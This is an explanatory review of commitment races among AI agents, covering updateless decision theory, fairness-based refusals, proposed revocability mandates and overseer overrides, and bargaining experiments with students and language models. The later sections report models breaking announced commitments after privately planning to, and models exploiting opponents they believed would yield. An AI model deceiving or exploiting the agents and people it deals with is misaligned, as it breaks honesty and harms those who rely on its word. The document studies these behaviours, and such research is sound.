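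Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had stayed out. But to check that promise, Clippy would have to find out what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never happened. DiGiovanni thinks this may be harder to verify than most commitments. As he acknowledges, Clippy's confidence may be misplaced, but Clippy still acts on it. DiGiovanni has since worked on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off. According to his *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, these changes don't require agreement on what is fair.

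### A good answer without a theory

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in principle. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thought others had got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He found it plausible that the solution is just for everyone to race as cleverly as possible, or for them to mix racing, trading and cooperating in some messy way.

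Yudkowsky conceded that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have. He also acknowledged the problem in *Ultimatum Game*. He intended the rule for agents that follow logical decision theory, which tells an agent to take into account that others may be predicting the output of its reasoning. If following that theory just means doing what you would have committed to earlier, two such agents seem to end up in what he calls "precommitment warfare", with neither having an obvious way to go first. He reported that nobody had formally derived a solution from any plausible theory.

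There has been progress on parts of the problem. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises and generalises the 2013 proposal by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. But it takes those sets as given, so the question of how an agent should decide what is fair remains open. In 2024 a reader asked Samin whether anyone could derive the recommended behaviour mathematically, and another reader recalled Yudkowsky saying about a year earlier that this was still an open problem.

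The missing theory matters for judging whether refusal is rational. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that someone known for refusing $4 with a 17 percent probability has a reputation for acting rationally, and needn't be seen as usefully irrational. Parfit would presumably disagree, since he thought it could be rational to become a threat-ignorer and still irrational to ignore a particular threat. An agent can follow the rule without settling this dispute, but its builder needs some reason to expect that it will follow the rule.

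### Why Kokotajlo was moderately optimistic

Kokotajlo agreed with much of what Yudkowsky said. By his narrow definition, an agent that refuses $4 for the sake of fairness isn't a consequentialist, and he had only claimed that consequentialists race. He also thought that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. He was less confident about the AIs that people will build. An expert asked to define rationality today would probably describe an agent that best-responds. Developers might build an AI that way, or the AI might pick up the idea early, since best-responding works well in many situations. By the time it could make itself wiser, it might already be caught in a race.

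Kokotajlo's optimism rests partly on what he expects the other agents to be like. Bullying is worthwhile only if most of them are cowards. If many have defences against exploitation, a bully wastes resources, gets into fights, and may find that everyone gangs up on it. He therefore thinks that agents which understand commitment races will tend to stop being consequentialists. He also doubts that realistic agents will start out as consequentialists unless somebody deliberately builds them that way. People have inherited defences against exploitation and have centuries of experience with oaths and ideas of fairness, from which AIs could learn. An AI could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it has found a good way to bargain.

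Dai was unconvinced by the comparison with people, who he thought handle threats terribly. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, for example, and many people give in even to empty threats. AIs that learn from humans or defer to them might be no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He expected AIs to squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually establish norms and a stable government.

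This is a good reason for optimism about AIs under some effective authority, but it helps less in the anarchic conditions that worried Kokotajlo most. Dai added that a superintelligent exploiter, unlike a human one, might not need to keep its victims alive or content. Kokotajlo accepted that AIs which defer to humans would be about as competent as those humans. He thought this, along with the possibility that people build naive consequentialists, accounted for a large part of the risk of a really nasty conflict.

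### An easy solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a 2025 post, argues that agents have plenty of time to think before they commit, because the only important deadline is when an agent looks at the others' commitments. An agent can refuse to look until it has finished thinking. Each side would then know that the other was committing without looking, and both would choose demands that were likely to be compatible.

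The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose both sides claim 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment triggers a smaller one, and each side ends up with 47 percent. But by the same arithmetic, two claims to 60 percent would leave each side with 20 percent, and two claims to two thirds would destroy the whole pie.

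On 13 April the writer added a note giving the solution a 75 percent chance of working. The risk was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by its threats before committing. By 16 April the writer had found a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent promises to resist all threats, except those from agents that bound themselves before realising that it would make this exception. The agent seems to lose nothing by making the exception. It avoids fighting opponents that can't back down, and it can't encourage anyone to become such an opponent, because the exception doesn't apply to those who anticipated it. If sensible agents make the exception for these reasons, agents that bind themselves in ignorance win, and the race may return.

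One commenter thought that refusing such demands could still discourage agents from binding themselves in the first place. If most opponents who won't back down are former bullies hiding their origins, others will start to suspect all of them. The writer found this plausible but was no longer certain that races would end fairly. The solution now supports only the more modest claim that small overlaps between demands needn't escalate into disaster.

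### Could a right to withdraw disarm the defence?

If Yudkowsky is right, sophisticated agents don't need a rule that keeps their commitments revocable, because none of them could gain by racing. Such a rule might still protect less sophisticated agents, but it could also interfere with the defence he recommends. Nobody in these exchanges considered such a rule, so this is an inference from their arguments.

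The defence requires an agent to refuse deals that it would be better off accepting at that moment. If a mandate made every refusal revocable, a player whose demand for $6 had failed could repeat it. An agent that applied the rule afresh each time would accept by the second attempt about 97 percent of the time, and the demander would average $5.83. An agent that considered only the $4 still available would withdraw its refusal at once, and the demander would get the full $6. A human overseer who could reverse the refusal would face the same temptation.

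Readers of Samin's post found a similar weakness when they asked what happens if the other side can make another offer. One proposed refusing to consider any further offer that is less than fair. Samin answered that a proposer could still exploit this by demanding $9, getting it about half the time, and falling back on an even split the other half, for an average of $7. He suggested rejecting such a proposer's opening offers outright and applying the rule only to its final offer, which works only if the last refusal is final.

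An agent may also have good reasons to reopen negotiations. The other side may have tried its alternative and found it worse than expected, or someone may have learned more about what the goods are worth. The reader who raised these cases knew of no strategy that allowed for them without being exploitable, because an agent can't always tell new information from a bargaining tactic.

The harm could spread beyond the agents that a mandate covers. Since the margin in Yudkowsky's formula is so small, a few agents known to withdraw their refusals could make greedy demands profitable against everyone, if demanders can't tell which agents those are. A narrower mandate could avoid much of this by making demands and threats revocable while letting agents make irrevocable refusals. Its drafters would then have to distinguish a refusal from a demand, which is difficult when an agent says it will refuse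 anything below $6.

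## Two updateless agents in Chicken

Yudkowsky's agent turns down a greedy demand because it follows the policy that looked best before anyone made the demand. An updateless agent makes every choice this way, using its starting beliefs to judge policies. The usual illustration is a coin-flip case called counterfactual mugging.

A stranger flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the stranger asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, the stranger predicts whether you would have paid on heads, and gives you $1,000 if you would have. Once you have seen heads, paying just leaves you $100 poorer. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), and refusing is worth nothing. Most agents would therefore like to commit to paying before the flip, but will refuse on heads if they haven't. An updateless agent pays even without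 a prior commitment, because it still gives tails the weight it had before the flip. With these sums, paying is the better policy as long as the stranger predicts correctly more than 55 percent of the time.

An agent can win a game of Chicken by the same reasoning. Suppose Ada decides, from her starting beliefs, that her best policy is to drive straight whatever Ben does. If Ben can tell, he swerves, just as he would if she had thrown out her steering wheel. She still has the wheel and could turn it at any moment, but if she sees that Ben has thrown out his, she drives straight anyway and they crash. Kokotajlo thought the pressure to commit early would push agents towards updatelessness, but others think updatelessness would end the race.

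### Why learning should do no harm

An agent that best-responds can lose by learning of others' commitments. Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that an updateless agent doesn't have this problem, because it responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted. If its earlier self would have wanted it to ignore the news, the agent can read it and act as it would have anyway, so it never needs to stay ignorant. The only exception he allowed was an opponent who punishes the agent just for having learned something, even though doing so leaves the opponent worse off.

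If he is right, updateless agents have no reason to commit before they learn about others, and the second premise of the race argument is false of them. One commenter argued that agents race only if learning about one another's commitments would harm them, and that it shouldn't harm an updateless agent, which can always do what it would have done in ignorance. Ada can spend a year studying Ben before they meet. If driving straight on was the right policy, nothing she reads will make her swerve, and if the right policy was subtler, her reading will help her carry it out. The commenter suspected that an updateless driver facing a Ben who won't swerve would go straight just often enough to make him regret not swerving, which is similar to the randomised refusals Yudkowsky recommends.

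This argument is stronger than a general faith in the intelligence of future AIs. It assumes only that each agent can carry out a policy it has reason to adopt, not that the agents share an idea of fairness.

### Deciding in advance what to ignore

Yudkowsky was responding to an argument by Soto, who had described updateless agents as scared to learn. Soto accepted that a well-designed one doesn't avoid information, and said he had perhaps caricatured them unfairly. His main worry was that an agent must decide, for each thing it might learn, whether to let that information affect its later actions. If Ada lets her driving depend on what Ben does, she can avoid a crash when he won't swerve, but if he knows this, he has every reason not to swerve. If she ignores what he does, he can't bully her, but she may crash. No rule for making this choice is right for all starting beliefs, so Ada and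 Ben must each rely on their own, and the policies they choose may be incompatible.

Soto thinks an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the information has already affected the agent, and others can exploit that. Otherwise, the agent is still relying on its starting beliefs.

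Thinking raises the same difficulty. Suppose the stranger uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and pays out if the digit is odd. An agent that calculated the digit and acted on the answer would have updated. Working out what Ben is likely to do is the same kind of learning, so a fully updateless agent would have to choose its policy before it had thought very hard. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, points out that the best theory then available for forming beliefs about unfinished calculations guaranteed almost nothing about how good early beliefs would be. Dai counts this among the unsolved problems of updateless decision theory (UDT). In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that commitment races extend into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out, and that it isn't clear how to be updateless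 about one's own reasoning.

One reader suggested a compromise: agents would always act on the results of their own thinking and be updateless only about what they observe. No agent would then have a reason to stop thinking early. Soto answered that this works if every agent does it, but one that sees an advantage in doing otherwise may not. Kokotajlo has called it plausible that such a compromise would help somewhat, though he wished he could explain exactly why.

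Demski, a researcher on the foundations of AI agents, also described what happens when two updateless agents meet. An updateless agent has an advantage over opponents who best-respond, because it in effect decides before they do. But when two updateless agents meet, they can't both fix their policy first and also understand how the other will respond. Each tries to decide first how to decide, which Demski called "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The race also leaves less time to choose a policy, which is harder than choosing a single action. He compared the procedure to coordinating by having everyone write down a decision at the same time, without seeing anyone else's.

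An updateless agent can coordinate with the other versions of itself that might have existed, since they all start from the same beliefs. Separate agents may start from different beliefs. Demski notes that people's beliefs agree as much as they do because everybody has spent a long time learning about the same world. If two agents set aside what they have learned, they may share few beliefs.

DiGiovanni reached a similar conclusion more directly. If neither agent lets its demand depend on the other's, they are playing Chicken as though neither could see the other. Each should drive straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and nothing ensures that their starting beliefs are the same or compatible. If the two drivers who were each 92 percent sure that the other would swerve were ordinary drivers who could see each other, one of them might still swerve at the last moment.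 But updateless drivers who have each settled on driving straight whatever they see will crash.

Soto doubts that greater intelligence would help agents avoid this as reliably as it helps them elsewhere. As a machine improves at Go, it can beat a human more easily but not a copy of itself, because the copy has improved too. More intelligent agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick one another out of a larger share. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or would cooperate easily from the start without commitment races.

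He was also unsure which agents would last. An agent that stakes everything on its starting beliefs resembles a gambler who bets too much each time and eventually goes broke, but one that always adapts may lose its resources to bullies.

### Foolish commitments and incompatible demands

Two things can go wrong in a commitment race, and updatelessness helps with only one of them. The first is that an agent may commit foolishly because it has missed something that would have changed its mind without weakening its position. The Nash AI, for example, may never have thought of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. DiGiovanni grants that a suitable form of updatelessness could deal with such cases, provided that agents can reason this way when it matters and can convince others that they do. He thinks both are big assumptions.

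Agents can also make incompatible demands without overlooking anything. Suppose the Nash AI and the Kalai AI both know both principles, and each is confident that the other will back down. Together they will still demand 116⅔ hours when only 100 are available. Neither can discover anything that would change its policy, since each already allowed for a stubborn opponent and judged the risk worth taking. DiGiovanni regards this as the fundamental problem.

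Yudkowsky's defence convincingly answers the claim that updateless agents must fear information, but it doesn't show that their demands will be compatible. Agents could study one another thoroughly, for as long as they liked, and still crash because their policies came from different starting beliefs.

### Alice and the crazy predictor

An agent that sticks strictly to its starting beliefs can still make foolish commitments. Those beliefs gave no weight to possibilities it had never thought of, so its policy doesn't account for them. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed a remedy in *Open-minded updatelessness*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AIs.

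The example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, but it perfectly foresees Alice's response. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor best-responds to what it foresees. It dares if Alice would swerve in response, and it swerves if she would dare regardless. Alice's best policy against it is therefore always to dare.

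A "crazy" predictor dares no matter what Alice's policy is. It may want a crash, or it may have made a mistake. More realistically, it may have bound itself to some idea of fairness that Alice hasn't thought of. If she knows that such predictors exist but can't tell whether she is facing one, her best policy depends on how common she thinks they are.

| Chance that the predictor is crazy | Alice always dares | Alice swerves if the predictor dares |
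|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 |

The right-hand column never changes, because a normal predictor foresees that Alice will swerve and so dares, just as a crazy one does. Swerving becomes the better policy when the chance of a crazy predictor exceeds one in ten.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans always to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. When it dares instead, she realizes for the first time that it might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan and loses 10 if the predictor really is crazy. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, had she been aware of them. If her answer is above one in ten, she adopts the policy she would have chosen given that probability, and swerves.

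The three researchers don't specify how she should arrive at this figure. As an illustration, they imagine that Alice considers every type of predictor equally likely, which gives crazy ones a probability of one half, but they admit this is unrealistic. She might do better to consider how often the evolutionary processes that shape her opponents produce crazy ones.

An open-minded agent may still refuse to back down when backing down would be better at the time. Suppose Alice decides that she should have put the chance of a crazy predictor at 5 percent, and she keeps her policy of daring. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she can now infer that the one in front of her is crazy and that they are about to crash. She would lose 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. She drives on because a policy of swerving in this position would have led every normal predictor to dare.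 A summary of *Open-minded updatelessness* that Demski last edited in May 2026 describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence".

### What an exit costs

One commenter objected that an agent with any way of revoking its commitment gives up value in the standard game of Chicken. A normal opponent that sees Alice might back down will dare, and she will lose a game she would otherwise have won. The commenter added that a crazy predictor is no different in practice from a normal one that committed first.

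In the example, if Alice puts the chance of a crazy predictor above one in ten, a normal predictor can foresee that she will change her mind when it dares. So it dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded Alice would have got. Her new estimate may also be wrong. If only one predictor in a hundred is crazy but she puts the chance at one half, she loses 1 in every game, while a closed-minded Alice would lose 0.1 on average.

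Alice could also adopt a version of open-mindedness that never changes policy when doing so would let others exploit her. She would then dare every time and crash into every crazy predictor. *Open-minded updatelessness* rejects this version for putting too much weight on avoiding exploitation. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and thought them common enough, she would have chosen to swerve, accepting that normal predictors would exploit her. She defers to that better-informed version of herself when she changes her policy now.

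Kokotajlo objected that if agents revise their starting beliefs when somebody surprises them, others can race to surprise them. An agent could make an outlandish threat just to make its target aware that some agents make such threats, so that the target revises its beliefs and gives in. He saw this as the original problem again. A defender of open-mindedness replied that opponents can exploit an open-minded agent only by making it aware of things it would have wanted to know anyway.

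This is a good answer to the charge that open-minded agents choose badly. They are no easier to exploit than an agent with the same beliefs that had known everything from the beginning. But a normal predictor still has a reason to bully, because it gains by daring against any Alice who thinks crazy predictors are common, whether she has always known about them or has just found out.

### The same coin, every week

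Demski defended the idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a mugging that repeats every week. The coin has landed the wrong way and you have paid your $100. A week later the stranger comes back and asks for another $100 because of the same flip. Had it gone the other way, you would be receiving $10,000 a week. The calculation that favoured the first payment also favours this one and every weekly payment after it. Over fifty years you would hand over about $260,000 for the sake of $26 million you know you will never get. A strictly updateless agent keeps paying. Demski expected many readers to feel like fools by the hundredth week, but one commenter thought fifty years of payments sounded like a pretty good bet.

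He later decided another of his examples was more persuasive. In it, an agent starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that it will find itself in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to respond to news in the ordinary way. It finds itself on Earth instead, where it refuses to pay the mugger because the lizards would have rewarded refusing. An agent needs very broad starting beliefs to learn about an unfamiliar world, and those beliefs will include plenty of nonsense. Strict updatelessness may let that nonsense influence the agent forever.

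In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader pointed out that ordinary agents have a similar problem, since one might give up apples for life because it believes a god will reward it after death. Demski thought the problem was much worse for updateless agents. Another reader suggested that worlds that reward a behaviour would often cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he still expected that an updateless agent with broad beliefs would often be influenced more by imaginary alternatives than by what it knew about its own world.

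In Demski's main argument, some people want to build an updateless AI with their own starting beliefs. They have narrowed these down to two candidates and can't tell which is theirs, but the AI will be able to. If the AI treats the two as equally likely forever, the result will be a catastrophe by the standards of the right one, so its builders would want it to find out which is right and act on the answer. Demski thinks anybody still working out what to believe is in much the same position as this AI, and should also be willing to revise their starting beliefs.

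An imaginary opponent in the essay objected that the compromise wouldn't last, because an agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that even strictly updateless agents would keep their way of deciding. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when several kinds of updateless agent would keep theirs.

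*Open-minded updatelessness* also lists several reasons why an open-minded agent might close its mind. It might want to save computing power, or fear acquiring beliefs that it now rejects. A fixed policy might also be easier for others to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. This last reason is the motive behind commitment races, and being open-minded doesn't remove it.

Demski turned his defence into a concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). It treats the hypotheses in an agent's starting beliefs as parties to a negotiation. The agent follows the policy given by the Nash bargaining solution, or updates on what it knows if the hypotheses can't agree. No hypothesis does worse than it would if the agent updated, so a world like the lizards' should have less influence over the others. This may make an agent's commitments less foolish, but it doesn't determine which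 of two agents should swerve.

### A steering wheel that still works

A revocability mandate would do little to constrain an updateless agent. An updateless Ada can swerve whenever she likes, but her reasoning leads her not to. She hasn't thrown anything out of the window, signed a contract or placed a bet. Philosophers call this resoluteness, and Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* discusses arguments that a rational agent can keep to a plan in this way. A resolute Ada could fully comply with a ban on irrevocable commitments, and a Ben who understood her would still have to swerve.

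A stricter mandate could let a human overseer override the agent's choice. In Alice's case, if the overseer always swerves when the predictor dares, every predictor will dare, and Alice will get −1 each time. If nobody intervenes, she crashes only into the crazy predictors. The override leaves her better off only if more than one predictor in ten is crazy, and in that case an open-minded Alice with accurate beliefs would have swerved anyway. An overseer is useful mainly if Alice misjudges her opponents, or if a crash would also hurt bystanders whose losses she doesn't count.

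Regulators could instead set requirements for how developers build agents. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* argues that developers should want agents that keep updating at least until they are smarter and know more than we do. Such agents would be less likely to act on a foolish early policy, but easier to bully. A milder requirement would make agents reconsider their policies when they discover a possibility they had missed. Soto suggested a similar measure for emergencies, in which developers who saw a young AI about to make a naive commitment could teach it things they were already fairly sure were safe for it to know, such as safe Pareto improvements.

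Inspectors would find such requirements much harder to check than a cancellation clause in a contract. Even if they staged games of Chicken against opponents that can't swerve, they couldn't tell whether an agent that drove straight on was closed-minded, was open-minded but expected such opponents to be rare, or was reckless.

A mandate aimed at contracts, deposits and locked code would still affect agents that can't read one another's reasoning. Ada's resolve wins the game only if Ben knows about it, so if he can't read her reasoning, she needs a visible device like these to make her commitment credible. One commenter pointed out that agents can also make themselves hard to predict, for example by making some choices at random. As agents get better at reading one another, they will need visible devices less, and the mandate will do less to stop a race.

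## Experiments in which people and language models could bind themselves

The second and third premises of the race argument are that bargainers will want to commit before they learn about one another, and that some will then make incompatible demands. Both are partly claims about behaviour. Economists have let people bind themselves in laboratory experiments with real money at stake, and researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models.

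### Dividing twelve euros

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of students divide 12 euros. The proposer suggested a division, and the responder set the smallest amount they would accept. If the proposer offered less than that, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

The experiment had three versions. In the plain ultimatum game, the proposer didn't know the responder's minimum. In the responder-only game, the responder first committed to a minimum, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. In the two-sided game, both players committed at the same time and then bargained over whatever was left. If their commitments added up to more than 12 euros, the deal failed. Nobody could withdraw a commitment.

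The 288 participants were students in Jena, 96 in each version. They kept the same role for 16 rounds, with a new partner in each. Half of them earned 11 euros or more.

If players care only about money, a responder in the plain game should accept anything, so the proposer should take all 12 euros. In the responder-only game, the responder should commit to 10 euros, which leaves the proposer 2 euros, the same as if the deal failed. The two-sided game is less clear, because any two commitments that add up to 12 can be stable. But a proposer with any doubt about the responder's choice should wait. If the responder has committed to 7, a proposer who waited can offer 7 and keep 5, while one who has already committed to 6 gets only 2 because the deal fails. By this reasoning, proposers shouldn't commit at all, and responders should again demand 10.

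| Version | Predicted division (proposer, responder) | What experienced players did |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ultimatum game | 12, 0 | About 80% of proposers asked for 7 or more; responders' minimum averaged about 4 |
| Responder-only game | 2, 10 | About 80% of responders committed to 5 or 6 |
| Two-sided game | 2, 10 | Nearly everyone in both roles committed to 5 or 6 |

No responder committed to 10 euros in either game. The most common commitment was 6 euros, an equal split. Responders also demanded slightly less when proposers could commit too, apparently because the two commitments could clash.

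The proposers' behaviour in the two-sided game fits the second premise surprisingly well. They committed without knowing what the responder would do, although they would have lost nothing by waiting. But the commitments were compatible, so committing early did little harm once players had some experience.

### Why so few greedy commitments?

A preference for equal shares can't by itself explain the results, because proposers in the plain game were much greedier than responders in the responder-only game, who had the same kind of advantage. Chlaß and Miettinen think that people also respond to how much choice the other side has left them. In one model they consider, a responder who commits to more than 6 euros makes an equal split impossible, and the proposer then becomes spiteful. If each euro the responder gets then bothers the proposer as much as losing 67 cents, giving in to a demand for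 7 leaves the proposer with 5 euros but feels like getting about 33 cents. The proposer would rather let the deal fail, which is worth 2 euros.

This resembles the defence Yudkowsky recommends, although it comes from spite rather than policy. It also weakens the first premise, since committing first helps only against somebody who gives in. But the defence was not completely reliable, since about a fifth of the commitments in the responder-only game stayed above 6 euros throughout, and proposers partly learned to accept them.

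### The first round and the sixteenth

By the last round, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely in the responder-only game than in the plain game, and about 26 points more likely in the two-sided game. Clashing commitments had almost disappeared. Results in the plain game didn't improve with practice. The journal version, *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), reports that pairs in late rounds of the commitment games obtained almost 100 percent of the money available.

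By the end, responders earned over 2 euros more per round than in the plain game, while proposers earned about the same. Commitments that nobody could withdraw therefore raised the two sides' combined earnings, though the race argument might lead one to expect the opposite.

The results were less encouraging in the early rounds, when pairs in the two-sided game probably failed to agree slightly more often than pairs who couldn't commit. This is a rough estimate, because Chlaß and Miettinen report trends in agreement rather than a failure rate for each round. The chance of agreement in the two-sided game rose by about 2 points a round relative to the plain game, which over fifteen rounds comes to more than the final advantage of 26 points. However, Chlaß and Miettinen say that agreement was more likely from the outset, which is hard to reconcile with this trend.

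The payoffs are further evidence of this. The estimates imply that a pair in the two-sided game earned a total of roughly 9 euros in the first round. Since a pair gets 12 euros if it agrees and 2 if it doesn't, about three pairs in ten would have failed to agree. This gives some support to the third premise, because AI agents that meet only once may be more like students in the first round than students in the sixteenth.

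### How hard should it be to back down?

Chlaß and Miettinen made every commitment irrevocable. *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023; journal version 2024) let responders back down, at a penalty they chose themselves. Each responder announced the penalty along with the minimum they were committing to, and the proposer saw both before making an offer.

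If the responder's minimum is 6, for example, a penalty of 4 makes the commitment only partial, because accepting an offer of 5 still leaves them 1 after the penalty. A penalty of 6 or more makes the commitment fully credible.

Fewer than 40 percent of responders chose a penalty that high, even though proposers were more likely to make a larger offer when responders did. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to choose partial commitments.

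Chen and colleagues tested whether people chose partial commitments so that they could get out of a deadlock. They told some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept, and the results suggested that people did not choose partial commitments for this reason. Chlaß and Miettinen report that this information did not change responders' commitments at all, whereas in their own experiment responders asked for less when proposers could commit.

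Many people therefore keep a way out even when no rule requires it, though apparently not because they foresee a clash. A revocability mandate that capped the penalty for backing out would make little difference to them. It would mainly affect the minority who chose full commitments and received better offers as a result.

### Committing not to look

The second premise also implies that agents may avoid information about others. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this in a game where one player demanded a share and then the other did. A second player who sees the first demand can do no better than take what is left, so the first player can demand nearly everything. The second player could prevent this by committing in advance not to see the demand, much like Ada putting on a blindfold.

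The published version, *Do people make strategic commitments?*, found that people did learn to do this, but only after substantial time. It found only weak evidence that the physical timing of moves mattered, which fits Kokotajlo's view that clock time matters less than what each side knows. In another experiment, *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, players could decline to learn which of two games they were playing, and their partners knew about the choice. Participants understood that declining could change how their partner behaved.

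These results make the second premise believable, but they don't show a natural rush to commit. People had to discover the tactic of avoiding information. Language models may need less time to find it, since their training data includes plenty of game theory.

### Language models in Chicken

In *GT-HarmBench*, the largest test of language models in Chicken, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios on topics such as weapons and medical trials. Of these, 379 had the structure of Chicken. Each of 15 models played both sides of every scenario.

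Most models were cautious in Chicken when nobody could commit. Both sides swerved in 77 percent of the scenarios on average, with rates of 97 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, 40 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 27 percent for Qwen3 8B. In the written reasoning of four models, avoiding catastrophe came up more often in Chicken than in any other game.

Cobben and colleagues then added information about the other side to the prompts of six models. In one version, they told each model that a legal agreement with significant penalties bound the other party to swerve. Mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent. When they told the models only that the other party had promised to swerve, in a non-binding message, crashes rose to 26 percent.

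This is good evidence that models often best-respond to what they believe about the other side, as the first premise requires. It is weaker evidence for the third premise, because the crashes came from false information about commitments rather than from two commitments to incompatible demands. Each model received the same reassurance about its opponent, but no contract restrained either of them. If both contracts had been real, both drivers would have swerved.

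The experiment's added prompts also never told a model that the other driver was bound to go straight, which is the case that matters most for a race. So the experiment can't show whether models would give way or sometimes refuse, as Yudkowsky would.

The result still supports the earlier worry about a mandate that covers only some agents, because models exploited an opponent they expected to yield.

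Small changes in presentation also affected the results. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, models playing Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma became more self-interested, and the share of outcomes that were best for both sides together fell by 10.6 percentage points. They found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how well its choices served both sides, so the results are little help in predicting what stronger models would do.

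### Announcements that mean different things

Commitments work only if others know how to interpret them. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played ten rounds of six games. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted, with no penalty for breaking its word.

How often models broke their announcements depended on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7 percent of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15.3 percent of the time in a game that rewarded everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the games where models deceived most, they had already planned privately to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke.

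The game most like Chicken was the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice. GPT-5.2 broke its word more often in later rounds of this game, with the rate rising from 10 percent to over 30 percent. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely on others to volunteer.

Groups that mixed models had a further problem, because some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages with no direct effect on payoffs. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. This counts against assuming that agents from different developers will recognise one another's commitments, let alone choose compatible ones.

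### Contracts, and the missing race

Language models do better with contracts that change both sides' incentives. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six models consistently chose the selfish option in one-shot dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. They compared four remedies, and the most effective were contracts, which required players to pay one another depending on their actions, and mediators, which could act on the players' behalf. In these games, unlike in Chicken, the players aren't each trying to make the other back down.

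In *FRP-38*, a study by the blockchain research group Flashbots, commitment devices also helped earlier models (Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) cooperate. But GPT-4 sometimes accepted contracts that restricted apple picking where apples were plentiful, then picked them anyway and incurred the penalty. These look like foolish commitments, and GPT-4 made them without being in a commitment race.

None of these experiments tests a commitment race directly. A direct test would have to let each player choose when to bind itself while it was still learning about the other. It would also need a version in which players could withdraw their commitments, to find out whether this prevented clashes or only encouraged bolder demands.

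Several recent studies contain parts of such a test:

- *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has models claim shares of 100 tokens at the same time, and both get nothing if the claims exceed 100. It also includes Chicken with ordinary and higher crash costs.
- *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a game with Chicken's payoff order for ten rounds, but its messages bind nobody.
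- *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a game that ends as soon as anyone attacks, and attacking a passive opponent pays best. This creates pressure to move first, but the players attack rather than commit.
- *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) separates what models declare from what they do in simulated nuclear crises, to see whether they use Schelling's logic of commitment.

### Would AI agents settle on half?

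The students' success depended heavily on a shared idea of fairness, since nearly all of them settled near an equal split of the 12 euros, or 6 each. Another division was also reasonable. The proposer was sure of 2 euros even without a deal, so splitting only the gain from agreement equally would have given the proposer 7 and the responder 5. If the proposer had favoured equal gains and the responder equal totals, they would have committed to 7 and 6, which add up to more than 12, and the deal would have failed. The Nash AI and the Kalai AI face the same problem on a larger scale.

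Language models learn from human writing and may share the preference for equal splits. That preference helps less when there is no obvious equal split. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models performed poorly at a bargaining task when the players' positions were unequal. Cobben and colleagues also tested a game in which both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Even when a model played against itself, the two sides chose the same option only 47 percent of the time.

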